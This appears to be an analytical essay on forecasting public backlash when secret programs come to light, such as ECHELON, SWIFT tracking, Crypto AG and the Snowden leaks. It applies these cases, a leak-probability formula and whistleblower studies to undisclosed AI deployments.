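# How people react when secret technology programs come to light, and what this predicts for undisclosed AI

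## Undisclosed deployments, backlash and the past programs worth comparing

Governments and companies have long used new technology without telling the people it affects. Intelligence agencies have copied telegrams, tapped satellite links and bought a firm that made cipher machines. Companies have run experiments on their own customers. Some of these programs later became public, and the responses ranged from abolition to indifference. Artificial intelligence could also be used in secret, since a company can run a model for months before announcing it, and an army may never announce one. The obvious way to start forecasting the reaction to such a system is to look at how people reacted when they found out about the earlier programs.

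Suppose a European benefits office has spent two years using a language model, rented from an American company, to read claimants' emails and flag suspected fraud without telling them. A newspaper then publishes the system's operating manual. How likely is parliament to end the system or restrict it by law within a year?

Remembered cases of uproar are a poor basis for predicting a backlash against an undisclosed deployment, though they lead most people to call one "very likely" at first. Most of the work in making a good forecast is finding a better basis.

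### The terms of the forecast

An *undisclosed deployment* is real use of a technology that the people affected, or the public, do not know about. A prototype in a laboratory doesn't count. For AI, the term covers three different situations.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines *internal deployment* as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". This can happen before a public release or without one. The paper focuses on systems built on *frontier models*, which are at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Companies sometimes disclose internal deployment. Google, for example, has told the public that AI writes a good part of its code. But outsiders usually don't know which model is used, how capable it is or what permissions it has, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged a large information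 gap on these points.

*Classified deployment* is use by a military or intelligence body under legal secrecy. Under that secrecy, an insider who talks may go to prison, and a judge may refuse to let the evidence into open court. *Covert use on the public* means that an agency or company uses the system on ordinary people without telling them, as the benefits office did. It doesn't require a secrecy law. The categories can overlap, for instance when a police force borrows a classified tool and uses it on residents.

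*Exposure* is the moment an undisclosed deployment becomes publicly known. In a *leak*, someone reveals it without authorization. Accidents expose some deployments, as when an aircraft crashes or a clerk publishes the wrong file, and courts and records requests force others into the open. In a *self-disclosure*, the responsible organization reveals the deployment voluntarily. Some programs have no single moment of exposure because they become known in pieces over decades.

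*Backlash* means a measurable adverse reaction, and a forecaster needs to specify which one. Public opinion may shift, which polls can detect if there was an earlier poll to compare against. Employees may revolt, and how much that matters depends on *employee leverage*, the harm that staff can do to an employer by refusing work, organizing or leaving. Policy may change, but a *policy reversal* means that someone ends the program or restricts it by law. A program that continues under a new name, in another agency or with a new legal basis does not count as a reversal. Foreign governments, customers or engineers may also lose trust or stop doing business with the organization responsible. One of these outcomes often occurs without the others, so a program can be unpopular without being at risk of ending.

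### Why a list of scandals overstates backlash

The standard way to begin a forecast is to collect similar past cases (the *comparison set*) and count how often the outcome occurred among them (the *base rate*). But people collect the scandals they remember, and they remember them because the public reacted. They leave out exposures that led to only two newspaper articles and a parliamentary question.

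Suppose 100 secret programs have been exposed, and 30 of those exposures led to serious backlash. A forecaster who remembers 27 of those 30 cases, but only 7 of the other 70, would estimate a base rate of 79 percent (27 of 34) when the true rate is 30 percent.

In general, let $p$ be the true share of exposures that led to backlash, $q$ the share on the list, $a$ the chance that a case with backlash gets onto the list, and $b$ the chance that a case without backlash does. Then

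$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

The odds that a case on the list is loud are the true odds multiplied by how many times more memorable loud cases are than quiet ones, which is nine in the example. Dividing by that ratio recovers the true rate of 30 percent, but nobody knows the ratio for secret technology programs. If it were three, the same list would imply a true rate of 56 percent.

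So the arithmetic shows the direction of the error but can't correct it precisely. It is better to look for cases in sources that record exposures whether or not anyone cared, such as parliamentary archives, court dockets and released government files, and to choose them by their features before checking how they ended. Some quiet cases are also worth studying closely to see how the reaction faded. ECHELON, the tracking of SWIFT bank transfers and the CIA's ownership of Crypto AG were all large programs, two of them reaching across most of the world's governments, and none ended because of its exposure. Adding them to a list of scandals would not show how often exposure causes a backlash, because they were chosen for being quiet.

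### Three exposures that faded

ECHELON was a system for intercepting phone calls, faxes and emails, which the United States ran with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The press had already reported rumors about it when a study for the European Parliament devoted two pages to it in January 1998. *The ECHELON Affair* (Piodi and Mombelli, 2014) uses Parliament's archives to reconstruct what happened next. Members began asking questions, and the other European institutions avoided answering them. The Council, where the member governments sit, replied that it was "not aware of the matters mentioned by the Honourable Member". The Commission would act only on official information, which nobody would supply.

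In 2000 the European Parliament created a temporary committee on Echelon, after motions for a formal committee of inquiry had failed. A delegation flew to Washington in May 2001, where the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Departments of State and Commerce cancelled their meetings with it. In the summary published as the European Parliament's *Echelon interception system*, members conceded that they had no formal proof but considered the network's existence beyond doubt. They also disputed some of the press coverage, saying that the system could not intercept most communications and that its operators could analyze only a small part of what they caught.

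On 5 September 2001 Parliament adopted the committee's resolution by 367 votes to 159, with 34 abstentions. According to Agence Europe's *Parliament calls for a European surveillance system to be set up* (2001), members wanted every EU state to guarantee all its citizens the same high level of protection against interception. The adopted text no longer included a recommendation asking Britain to explain its part in the alliance. The September 11 attacks took place six days after the vote.

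A year later, the Council and the Commission reported back with general plans for network security. The committee's chairman, Carlos Coelho, regretted that the report seemed forgotten, and Parliament passed a second resolution to complain about the poor response to the first. Piodi and Mombelli write that the affair inflamed public opinion as few parliamentary initiatives do, but that by 2014 it was "largely forgotten" and even the websites about it had been abandoned. They count the EU's later data-protection reform as part of its legacy. This seems generous, since the commissioner in charge of that reform was by then pointing to more recent American spying scandals.

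The September 11 attacks made surveillance harder to oppose, but they don't explain all of this, because the evasive answers, the cancelled meetings and the softened resolution came before them.

The SWIFT case provoked a much stronger reaction. SWIFT is a bank-owned company in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks. After September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering it to hand over records stored in the United States to trace terrorist money. The US government at first kept this from European governments, according to AICGS (2011), an American institute for German studies. Several of them were furious when the *New York Times* and other newspapers revealed it in June 2006. The US House of Representatives then passed a resolution that backed the program as lawful and condemned the leak, while the European Parliament demanded safeguards for personal data.

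Pew Research Center surveyed 2,003 American adults in July 2006 for *Public Holds Conflicting Views of Press Reports about Government Monitoring Bank Records*. Respondents thought, by 65 to 28 percent, that the story was something citizens should know about. They also thought, by 50 to 34 percent, that the press had hurt the country's interests by reporting it. Pew put each question to a different half of the sample, so the results don't show that the same people held both views. Only 24 percent had heard a lot about the program and 29 percent had heard nothing, a few weeks after it had been front-page news.

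A European panel found in 2006 that SWIFT had broken privacy law, according to JURIST's *EU Parliament approves deal allowing US access to suspected terrorists’ financial information* (2010). Europe gained real leverage later, when SWIFT changed its computer system. Until the end of 2009, SWIFT kept identical copies of its messages in Europe and the United States, so an American order reached all of them. On 1 January 2010 it split the system into a European zone and an American one, and the United States then needed an agreement with the EU to keep the program going. The European Parliament rejected the first version that February. It approved a revised one in July, by 484 votes to 109 with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *In decision hailed by US President, Parliament approves Swift II* (2010).

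The Europeans won conditions, including regular joint reviews, and the program won a legal basis. European authorities then began using it themselves, making 15 requests for searches in the first six months of the agreement, or two or three a month. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) reports 508 requests in the three years to November 2021, about fourteen a month. Nearly half of all the leads went to Europol, the EU's police agency. A forecaster in 2006 would have been right to predict that Europe would extract safeguards, though this took four years, but wrong to predict a policy reversal.

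Swissinfo reports that more than 100 countries bought cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG. From 1970, American intelligence and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company. They had it sell many customers machines with weak encryption, then read those customers' messages. In February 2020, journalists published parts of a leaked internal history of the operation. SecurityWeek reported that the revelations sent shock waves through Switzerland.

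The GPDel, the Swiss parliament's oversight committee for intelligence, spent most of that year investigating. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 who owned the company and had later used that knowledge, with American consent, to read foreign messages itself. The committee judged this lawful but objected that the service had not informed a series of defense ministers.

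The Swiss Federal Council's formal reply, *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), stated that other countries had hardly reacted and that Swiss foreign policy had suffered no harm. The government had an interest in saying so, but Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair* also describes a muted reaction abroad and gives a plausible reason for it. The victims were governments, and complaining would have meant admitting that they had bought rigged machines without noticing.

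People at the successor companies did suffer consequences. Swiss officials withdrew the companies' general export licenses in December 2019, knowing that publication was coming, and filed a criminal complaint in February 2020. Police seized almost 400 devices. Prosecutors dropped the case in December 2020, on the grounds that the intelligence service's involvement had made the exports a lawful official matter. The GPDel thought the complaint was politically motivated and carelessly prepared, which the government denied.

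*Sicherheit 2021* (Szvircsev Tresch, Wenger et al., 2021) found that Swiss confidence in the courts, the government and parliament was higher in January 2021 than a year before. The pandemic fell in the same twelve months and probably affected confidence far more than the revelations about the cipher firm did, so the survey shows at most that trust did not collapse.

Another reason for the calm is that the Crypto AG story had come out before. In the 1970s a former engineer told Swiss officers that the machines were deliberately weak, but an investigation went nowhere. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months as a suspected spy. Bühler then told his story to the press, a journalist wrote a book about it, and the federal police interviewed more than 20 people without result. The 2020 documents proved what specialists had believed for 25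 years, but by then there was little of the operation left to abolish, and its German partner had left in 1993.

### Backlash without secrecy

Programs announced in advance have also provoked backlash, so secrecy alone doesn't explain people's anger. In 1993 the White House openly proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device to which the government would have held spare keys. Engineers and civil-liberties groups opposed it so fiercely that the plan never took hold. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to its cloud storage against a database of known child-abuse images. It postponed the plan within a month and later gave it up. Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project of 2002, drew criticism after its own managers had described it in public. SWIFT tracking suffered its worst political setback in a February 2010 vote on a published agreement,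 when the program had been public knowledge for more than three years.

The forecast therefore has to estimate separately how much people would have objected to the system if its owner had announced it, and how much the concealment adds. In the benefits case, software that reads claimants' private emails would probably cause a row even if it were announced. The Crypto AG program depended on concealment, because no government knowingly buys a machine that lets its adversaries read its messages. A forecaster who attributes the whole reaction to secrecy will expect too much anger at dull hidden programs and too little at alarming disclosed ones.

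### Fourteen cases, without their endings

The following exposures make a workable pool of cases to compare. Years refer to the main exposure. The list omits outcomes because someone who can see how a case ended will find reasons why it is, or isn't, a good match.

| Program | Year | Route of exposure | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union | 1960 | Accident: Soviet forces shot down an aircraft | People and military sites in the Soviet Union |
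| SHAMROCK, copying of telegrams by the NSA | 1975 | Leak to newspapers, then a Senate inquiry | People sending telegrams to or from the US |
| Venona, decryption of Soviet cables | 1995 | Self-disclosure by the NSA | Soviet officials and their American contacts |
| ECHELON | 1998 | Press reports, then a parliamentary study | Governments, firms and individuals, mostly outside the five member countries |
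| Carnivore, FBI email interception | 2000 | Testimony by an internet provider's lawyer | Customers of US internet providers |
| NSA wiretapping without warrants | 2005 | Leak | People in the US in contact with people abroad |
| SWIFT bank-transfer tracking | 2006 | Leak | Bank customers worldwide |
| Police devices that imitate cell towers | 2011 | Court records | Phone users near the device |
| NSA phone-record and internet collection | 2013 | Leak | Americans and foreigners |
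| Hemisphere, drug investigators' access to AT&T call records | 2013 | Records request | Callers whose calls crossed AT&T's network |
| Facebook's experiment on users' emotions | 2014 | Self-disclosure in a research paper | About 689,000 users |
| Google's work on Project Maven, analysis of drone video | 2018 | Leak by staff | People under US drones abroad |
| Clearview AI, face search for police | 2020 | Records request, then a newspaper investigation | Anyone with a photo on the open web |
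| Crypto AG | 2020 | Leak of an internal history | Governments of more than 100 countries |

This pool has the bias described above, though less than a list of scandals would have. It leans heavily toward the United States and toward surveillance. Only Maven and Clearview depended on modern machine learning, and no case involves a company hiding a frontier model from the public. Half of the programs became public through leaks or press reports. This may be because secrets often get out that way, or only because those exposures become better known.

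### What to match on

Public reaction probably depends most on whether the targets are at home or abroad. The ECHELON committee's report explained that voters assume interception affects only foreigners, so they take little interest, and elected representatives follow their voters. It noted that US congressional hearings on the NSA had dealt only with whether Americans were affected. Polling fits this. Pew Research Center's *How Americans have viewed government surveillance and privacy since Snowden leaks* (2018) reports that 57 percent of Americans call it unacceptable for their government to monitor American citizens, while 60 percent accept the monitoring of foreign leaders. A program can be domestic in one country and foreign in another, as SWIFT tracking was, and each country then needs a separate forecast.

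Legality also depends on jurisdiction. According to the *SWIFT affair* entry in the Penguin Companion to the EU, the SWIFT transfers were legal in the United States and illegal in the EU. A finding that a program was lawful gives its defenders an argument, and in the Crypto AG case it also ended the criminal proceedings. For AI, the law may be less settled than it was for wiretaps. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU, and concluded that the word "deploy" could usually stretch to cover purely internal use. That wording leaves room for legal dispute after an exposure, so a forecaster should treat such a program as legally contested.

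When a secret program has a visible victim, reporters have a person to write about and courts have a plaintiff. ECHELON never really had one. There were stories of European firms losing contracts to American rivals, but in the best-known examples the intercepted calls had reportedly revealed bribery, which does little to win public sympathy, and a committee chairman had to invite injured companies to come forward. Bühler's case is a reason not to give this feature too much weight. He spent nine months in an Iranian prison and his own employer fired him, but although his suffering was highly visible, the program in his case outlived the publicity.

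Political allies decide whether an exposure becomes a party fight. In the 2006 bank-records survey, 82 percent of Democrats thought the public needed to know, while Republicans split almost evenly. The split widened with attention to the story, and 82 percent of Republicans who had heard a lot about it said the reporting had done harm. Each party's view can also reverse when the presidency changes hands. RTTNews' *Majority of Americans say NSA phone tracking is acceptable* compares a 2013 poll with one from 2006, when the president was from the other party. Overall support for NSA surveillance was about the same in both, but Republicans and Democrats viewed the two operations very differently. It therefore helps to check who governs at the time of exposure and whether the opposition approved the program when it was last in office. In the ECHELON affair, the large party groups had another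 reason for restraint, because one of the countries they would have been accusing was Britain, an EU member.

Secret programs can be easier to challenge when they depend on a private supplier. Critics of ECHELON could press only intelligence agencies, which could cancel a meeting and wait. SWIFT was a Belgian company, subject to European law, with banks for owners and customers. When it changed its architecture, the European Parliament gained a veto that it had not won through years of indignation. Swiss officials likewise found it easier to pull the licenses of Crypto AG's successors than to act against the CIA. Many AI deployments also have a supplier that critics can press, because an agency that uses a frontier model usually gets it from a company with other customers, a public reputation and staff who can quit.

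Forecasters can't match past programs on all five yes-or-no features, because the features make 32 combinations and there are only 14 cases. A sensible compromise is to require a match on the domestic-or-foreign feature and the supplier, then use the other features to adjust the estimate up or down.

For the benefits office, that rule excludes ECHELON and Crypto AG, however instructive they are, because the people reading about the system are the same people whose emails it scanned. SHAMROCK, Hemisphere and Clearview stay in, since each turned a private company's data or product on a government's own residents. The European half of the SWIFT case also stays in. In the benefits case, the legal position is doubtful, a wrongly accused claimant will turn up within days, and the American vendor has a contract that it may not want to defend. The remaining choice is when to judge the result, since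 the SWIFT affair looked insignificant after one year but had produced a treaty after four.

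## How likely a secret program is to come out, and how soon

In the benefits-office question, a newspaper already had the manual. When a system is still hidden, a forecaster also has to estimate the chance that it will become public by a given date. If that chance is 10 percent, and disclosure would be certain to cause an uproar, the forecast for an uproar is still only 10 percent.

The usual reason for thinking a big secret can't last is that someone would have talked. The physicist David Robert Grimes expressed this idea as a formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) and used it to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would have come out within about four years. The formula is simple enough to try on real programs, and its weaknesses indicate what a forecaster needs to find out.

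### The formula and its three cases

Suppose that $N$ people know a secret, and that each has the same small chance $p$ of giving it away in any one year, on purpose or by mistake. The chance that one person keeps it for the year is $1-p$, and the chance that all of them do is $(1-p)^N$. So the chance that somebody gives it away is

$$\phi = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

Grimes treats $\phi$ as the average number of fatal leaks per year and assumes that they arrive at random, at a steady rate. The chance of exposure by year $t$ is then

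$$L = 1-e^{-t\phi} = 1-\exp\left(-t\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)\right).$$

To estimate $p$, he used three secrets that had come out. PRISM was an NSA program for collecting internet communications, which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld treatment from them, until an employee, Peter Buxtun, finally exposed it in 1972. The third secret was that staff at the FBI's forensic laboratory had been giving courts unsound evidence, which their colleague Frederic Whitehurst revealed in the 1990s.

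| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly leak chance per person, $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

Nobody can observe $p$ directly, so Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of exposure by the date it came out, and solved for the smallest $p$ that fits. For PRISM, $\phi$ is 0.1155 a year, which adds up to 0.693 over six years. The chance of exposure in that time is then $1-e^{-0.693}$, or one half. Grimes calculated the other two rows the same way.

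If 300 people know about a program, its chance of exposure within one year is about 0.1 percent at the lowest $p$ and about 7 percent at the highest. If 3,000 people know, the range is about 1 percent to 41 percent.

That range is too wide to judge whether the risk is serious. The secret with 3,000 keepers might be nearly safe for the year or might have close to even odds of coming out, and there is no particular reason to trust the midpoint. The formula is more useful for comparisons. While the risk is small, ten times as many people means roughly ten times the risk, and so does ten times as many years, whichever $p$ is correct.

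The formula above holds only if the number of people stays the same. Grimes had also applied it to groups that shrink as members die, and his curves then showed the total chance of exposure going down after a few decades. That is impossible, as Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Grimes had published a fix in *Correction* (2016), five weeks after the original paper. It adds up the risk at each moment:

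$$L(t) = 1-\exp\left(-\int_0^t \left(1-(1-p)^{N(s)}\right)ds\right).$$

The results for a constant head count don't change, but the difference can be large for a program that grows. If 300 people know for six months and 3,000 know for the next six, the new formula with the highest $p$ gives a 26 percent chance that the secret comes out during the year. Using the final head count in the old formula gives 41 percent.

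### Why the range is so wide

PRISM and the FBI scandal both took six years to come out, so the sixty-fold gap between their leak rates ($p$) comes entirely from the number of people assumed to have known, which was 30,000 for PRISM and 500 for the FBI. Both numbers are guesses. The 30,000 is the entire staff of the NSA, and Robbins objects that this includes janitors, when perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew. If 500 people had known about PRISM, its $p$ would be the same as the FBI's.

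Grimes deliberately overcounted the people who knew each secret, to get a $p$ so low that nobody could accuse him of exaggerating how much people talk. That suits an argument against moon-landing conspiracy theories, but not a forecast. The error cancels out if a forecaster also uses the full payroll for the new program. But if the forecaster applies a payroll-based $p$ to a careful count of the people who really know, the estimated risk is too low, which is how 300 people end up with a risk of 0.1 percent.

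The upper end of the range, the FBI figure, is a better starting point for a count of real insiders. But it is based on a recent count of 500 forensic staff, and only 28 analysts did the hair comparisons at the center of the scandal, so $p$ may be too low. On the other hand, Grimes measured the time to exposure from 1992, when Whitehurst began writing to his superiors. Measuring from 1932, when the laboratory opened, would cut $p$ to 2.11 × 10⁻⁵. A few percent chance of exposure a year for 300 insiders is therefore only a defensible guess.

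*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), by the philosopher Kurtis Hagen, raises a problem that is harder to fix, which is that all three of the secrets Grimes used came out. Nobody can count the secrets that are still kept, and leaving them out makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. Hagen also argues that the Tuskegee secret lasted 40 years, because the doctors deceived the men from 1932. Grimes counts only from 1947, when penicillin was available and the men did not get it. Counting from 1932 lowers the Tuskegee $p$ by more than a third, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty about head counts.

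Chance also makes the estimate uncertain. Even if the formula and head count were exactly right, a single exposure date would be compatible, at 90 percent confidence, with rates from about a fourteenth to four times the estimate. Three cases are too few to narrow this range much, especially cases as different as these.

The formula also uses a probability, $\phi$, where a rate belongs. Since $\phi$ can't exceed 1, $L$ can't exceed $1-e^{-1}$, or 63 percent, in the first year, even if everyone on Earth knows the secret. Grimes reused the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) but measured time in weeks, which moves the 63 percent ceiling to the first week. This change also raises the highest estimate for 3,000 people from 41 to 52 percent, though the program is the same. The simpler expression $1-(1-p)^{Nt}$ avoids the ceiling and gives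 almost the same answers for small groups.

People don't leak independently. Colleagues share a view of whether the work is acceptable, and all see what happens to the first person who complains. Suppose that in half of all programs the staff are troubled by the work and leak at twice the highest rate, while in the other half nobody ever leaks. The average rate is the same as before, but the one-year chance of a leak among 3,000 people falls from 41 percent to 27 percent, because the extra leaks happen in programs that were likely to come out anyway.

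Finally, $p$ covers only disclosures by insiders, including accidental ones like the mistake that revealed Anthropic's model Claude Mythos to the public in 2026. It excludes discovery by outsiders. Court records and records requests exposed three of the fourteen programs listed earlier, and a lawsuit can force the release of a contract.

These risks depend on how many outsiders the program affects. The benefits office may have few insiders, but it has thousands of claimants, some of whom will ask why an investigator knows what they wrote in an email. If leaks have a 7 percent chance of exposing the system within a year, and everything else independently has a 10 percent chance, the combined chance is $1-0.93\times0.90$, or about 16 percent. The 10 percent is invented, but any estimate made in good faith is better than leaving these risks out, as the formula does.

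### Who talks, and who gets heard

The formula assumes that everyone who knows the secret is equally likely to reveal it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines who does, using 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, with intelligence the most common. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they reported, and roughly four in five of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87 percent had a moral motive, but many had other motives too. At least a third held a grudge, and 27 percent stood to gain money.

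The lists contain only well-known people whose reports had an effect, so these figures can't show what share of troubled employees speak up. They do suggest that $p$ depends heavily on what the program does. Thirty people who think a tool is wrong are more likely to expose it than three hundred who find it dull. Fear of retaliation lowers $p$, and that fear is reasonable, since between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation.

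At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which fits badly with a constant $p$. If people who talk mostly do so soon after they find out, the main risk to a secret comes from newcomers, and a wave of hiring or a new contractor adds more risk than another year with the same team. Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside the organization, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. Anyone who learns that an internal complaint was ignored therefore has reason to raise their estimate of the chance of exposure.

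Exposure can still take a long time. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it lasted a median of three years. The mean was about seven years because two cases ran for 26 and 38 years.

Insiders sometimes speak out about a secret program with little effect. Hagen points out that Snowden was not the first to describe the NSA's surveillance. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said in 2006 that the company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data, and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also warned about it. The press reported some of this, but little happened. In the Tuskegee case, a group that included a Public Health Service employee sent an editorial denouncing the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, with no result.

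Hagen is right that this refutes Grimes's assumption that any leak ends a secret, but the error affects a forecast less than Hagen suggests. Grimes dated each case by the leak that worked, so his $p$ already measures only successful leaks. The failed attempts are a reason to look at what evidence an insider could carry out. Snowden had documents, while Hans Bühler, in the Crypto AG case, had only a story, and the documents came out more than 25 years after it did. An insider can easily prove that an AI system exists if its instructions fit in a text file, but a capability that somebody only saw in a demonstration is easy to deny.

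### If AI projects need fewer people

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, expects AI secrets to last longer than older ones. His argument in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* is about AGI, which he defines as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He guesses that companies usually announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects this gap to grow because companies will restrict access to their most advanced work and AI will do more of the research, so fewer people will have to know than in earlier secret projects such as Google's Maven. He also expects leaders to have more reason to stay silent, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a forced shutdown.

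The arithmetic supports him on the head count. If 50 people know for nine months, the chance of exposure is below 1 percent even at the highest $p$. Outsiders may also have trouble detecting the program. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), covert AI work looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because chips and data centers are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

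It is less clear whether $p$ would stay the same in such a small group. Kokotajlo expects a few dozen people to be responsible for judging whether the system is safe, and they would have an obvious moral reason to talk if their employer overruled them. But he also expects companies to bring in the White House, partly because a president who is in on the secret will treat a whistleblower as a traitor. On the other hand, Joseph and Poznansky (2018) argue in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure* that access to modern communications makes covert missions more likely to come out.

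His three to nine months also measure the time until the company makes an announcement, usually because it has a product to sell, rather than how long a secret can survive under pressure. With 300 insiders and a gap of six months, the formula puts the chance of a leak before the announcement at between about 0.06 and 3.5 percent. So a model that its maker intends to release will most likely come to light through the maker's own announcement, and the release schedule predicts the date better than any leak rate. This reasoning doesn't apply to a system that its owner never means to announce.

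The argument also applies much better to internal deployment than to use on the public or in the field, because a model that runs only on its maker's computers has no victims to interview. Use in an operation can attract attention quickly. The press reported within weeks that the US military had used Anthropic's Claude in its January 2026 raid to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president.

### Secret from the public, known to Moscow

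Kokotajlo compares AGI to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, because the project stayed hidden from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The project is also a hard test for the formula. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. If we count the whole payroll, as Grimes does, the formula gives a 56 percent chance of exposure over two years at that size with the lowest $p$ and 86 percent with the highest. Yet the American public did not learn of the bomb until 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced that it had destroyed Hiroshima.

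In 1944 Congress authorized $800 million for the Manhattan Project through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. In a February 1945 memo, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson described how officials mentioned the project "in a general way" to appropriations subcommittees in closed sessions and declined to answer further questions. Officials also turned away the Senate's Truman Committee, which wanted to visit the site in Washington state. Its chairman, Harry Truman, learned what the project was for only after he became president.

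By then the secret was getting harder to keep. Patterson reported that members of Congress were growing restless, having heard from constituents about waste and mysterious construction. Congressman Engel threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson's remedy was to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being".

Classified information leaked throughout the Manhattan Project. The project's official history records more than 1,500 cases in which it reached unauthorized people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most seem to have been careless talk. Some investigations found nothing alarming. In one, agents traced sermons about the power of uranium 235 to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

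The worst press leak of the Manhattan Project came in March 1944, when the *Cleveland Press* described a guarded city at Los Alamos, named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its head and mentioned reports of tremendous explosions (Wellerstein, 2013, *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*). The article also repeated a rumor about a beam that stopped aircraft engines. Censors stopped *Time* from running a follow-up story. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, considered having the reporter drafted and sent to the Pacific until he learned the man was in his sixties.

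Wellerstein concludes that the Manhattan Project's secrecy depended a good deal on luck. It also depended partly on conditions that an AI company can't count on. Newspapers cooperated with a voluntary censorship system, and according to the official history, people kept quiet largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. Staff who hide a product from customers in peacetime can't be expected to show the same restraint.

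None of this kept out Soviet spies, though the project's official history praised the skill of its counterintelligence agents. Los Alamos National Laboratory now counts four spies who worked at its wartime site. One was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb. The fourth, Oscar Seborer, an Army technician, was not publicly identified as a spy until 2019.

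A rival government can know about a secret program for decades without the public finding out, because it looks for secrets deliberately, pays or persuades people to supply them, and has good reason to keep quiet about what it learns. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to learn about a secret AGI project whether or not Americans do. If he is right, an owner who defends secrecy as protection against foreign rivals may be hiding the system mainly from the public, and a report that foreign spies already know about it is little help in predicting when voters will find out.

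## How far public opinion moves and how long the change lasts

Polls can show how far voters' opinions shifted after a secret program was exposed only if pollsters had asked the same question beforehand, which is rare. The best-measured case is the NSA's collection of phone and internet records, which Edward Snowden exposed in June 2013. Pollsters had been asking Americans to weigh surveillance against the threat of terrorism for more than a decade by then, and they continued to ask afterward.

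The first stories came from classified documents that Snowden had taken. One revealed that the NSA used secret court orders to get records of millions of Americans' phone calls. Another described PRISM, which relied on data from large internet companies to track foreign suspects. Newspapers kept publishing stories from the documents for months. The US government charged Snowden with espionage, and he ended up in Russia.

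### The reaction to Snowden

The first polls showed little outrage. Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-Terror Tactic* (2013) reports a survey from 6–9 June in which 56 percent of respondents called the phone-records program an acceptable way to investigate terrorism and 41 percent called it unacceptable. Respondents thought investigating threats mattered more than protecting privacy by 62 to 34 percent, compared with 65 to 32 percent in January 2006.

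A week later, Pew Research Center's *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (2013) found that 48 percent of respondents approved of the government gathering phone and internet data to fight terrorism and 47 percent disapproved. Forty-nine percent thought the leak served the public interest and 44 percent thought it harmed the public interest, but 54 percent wanted the government to prosecute the leaker.

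The eight-point difference between the two polls, taken a week apart, probably came from their wording rather than a drop in support. The first question mentioned court orders and covered only phone records, while the second left out the courts and also covered internet data. Approval on the second question later fell from 50 percent in July 2013 to 40 percent in January 2014, according to Pew Research Center's *Obama’s NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014). The change of wording therefore probably made almost as much difference as six months of news, so a forecast about public opinion needs to specify the exact question.

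Sampling error limits how small a change in opinion a forecaster can detect. The June survey of 1,512 people had a margin of error of 2.9 points, so the margin for the difference between two such surveys is $\sqrt{2.9^2+2.9^2}$, or about 4 points. The rise in approval from 48 to 50 percent between June and July could easily be noise, but the fall to 40 percent was real. Views of the leaker hardly changed over the same months, with 56 percent in favor of prosecution by January.

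Since 2004, Pew has also asked whether people worry more that anti-terrorism policies go too far in restricting civil liberties or that they don't go far enough to protect the country. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Late August 2016 Survey Final Topline* (2016).

| Survey | Too far (%) | Not far enough (%) | Recent events |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2005 | 34 | 48 | |
| January 2006 | 33 | 46 | Exposure of NSA wiretapping without warrants |
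| October 2010 | 32 | 47 | |
| July 2013 | 47 | 35 | First Snowden stories |
| November 2013 | 44 | 39 | Further Snowden stories |
| September 2014 | 35 | 50 | Rise of the Islamic State (ISIS) |
| January 2015 | 37 | 49 | |
| December 2015 | 28 | 56 | Attacks in Paris and San Bernardino |
| August 2016 | 33 | 49 | |

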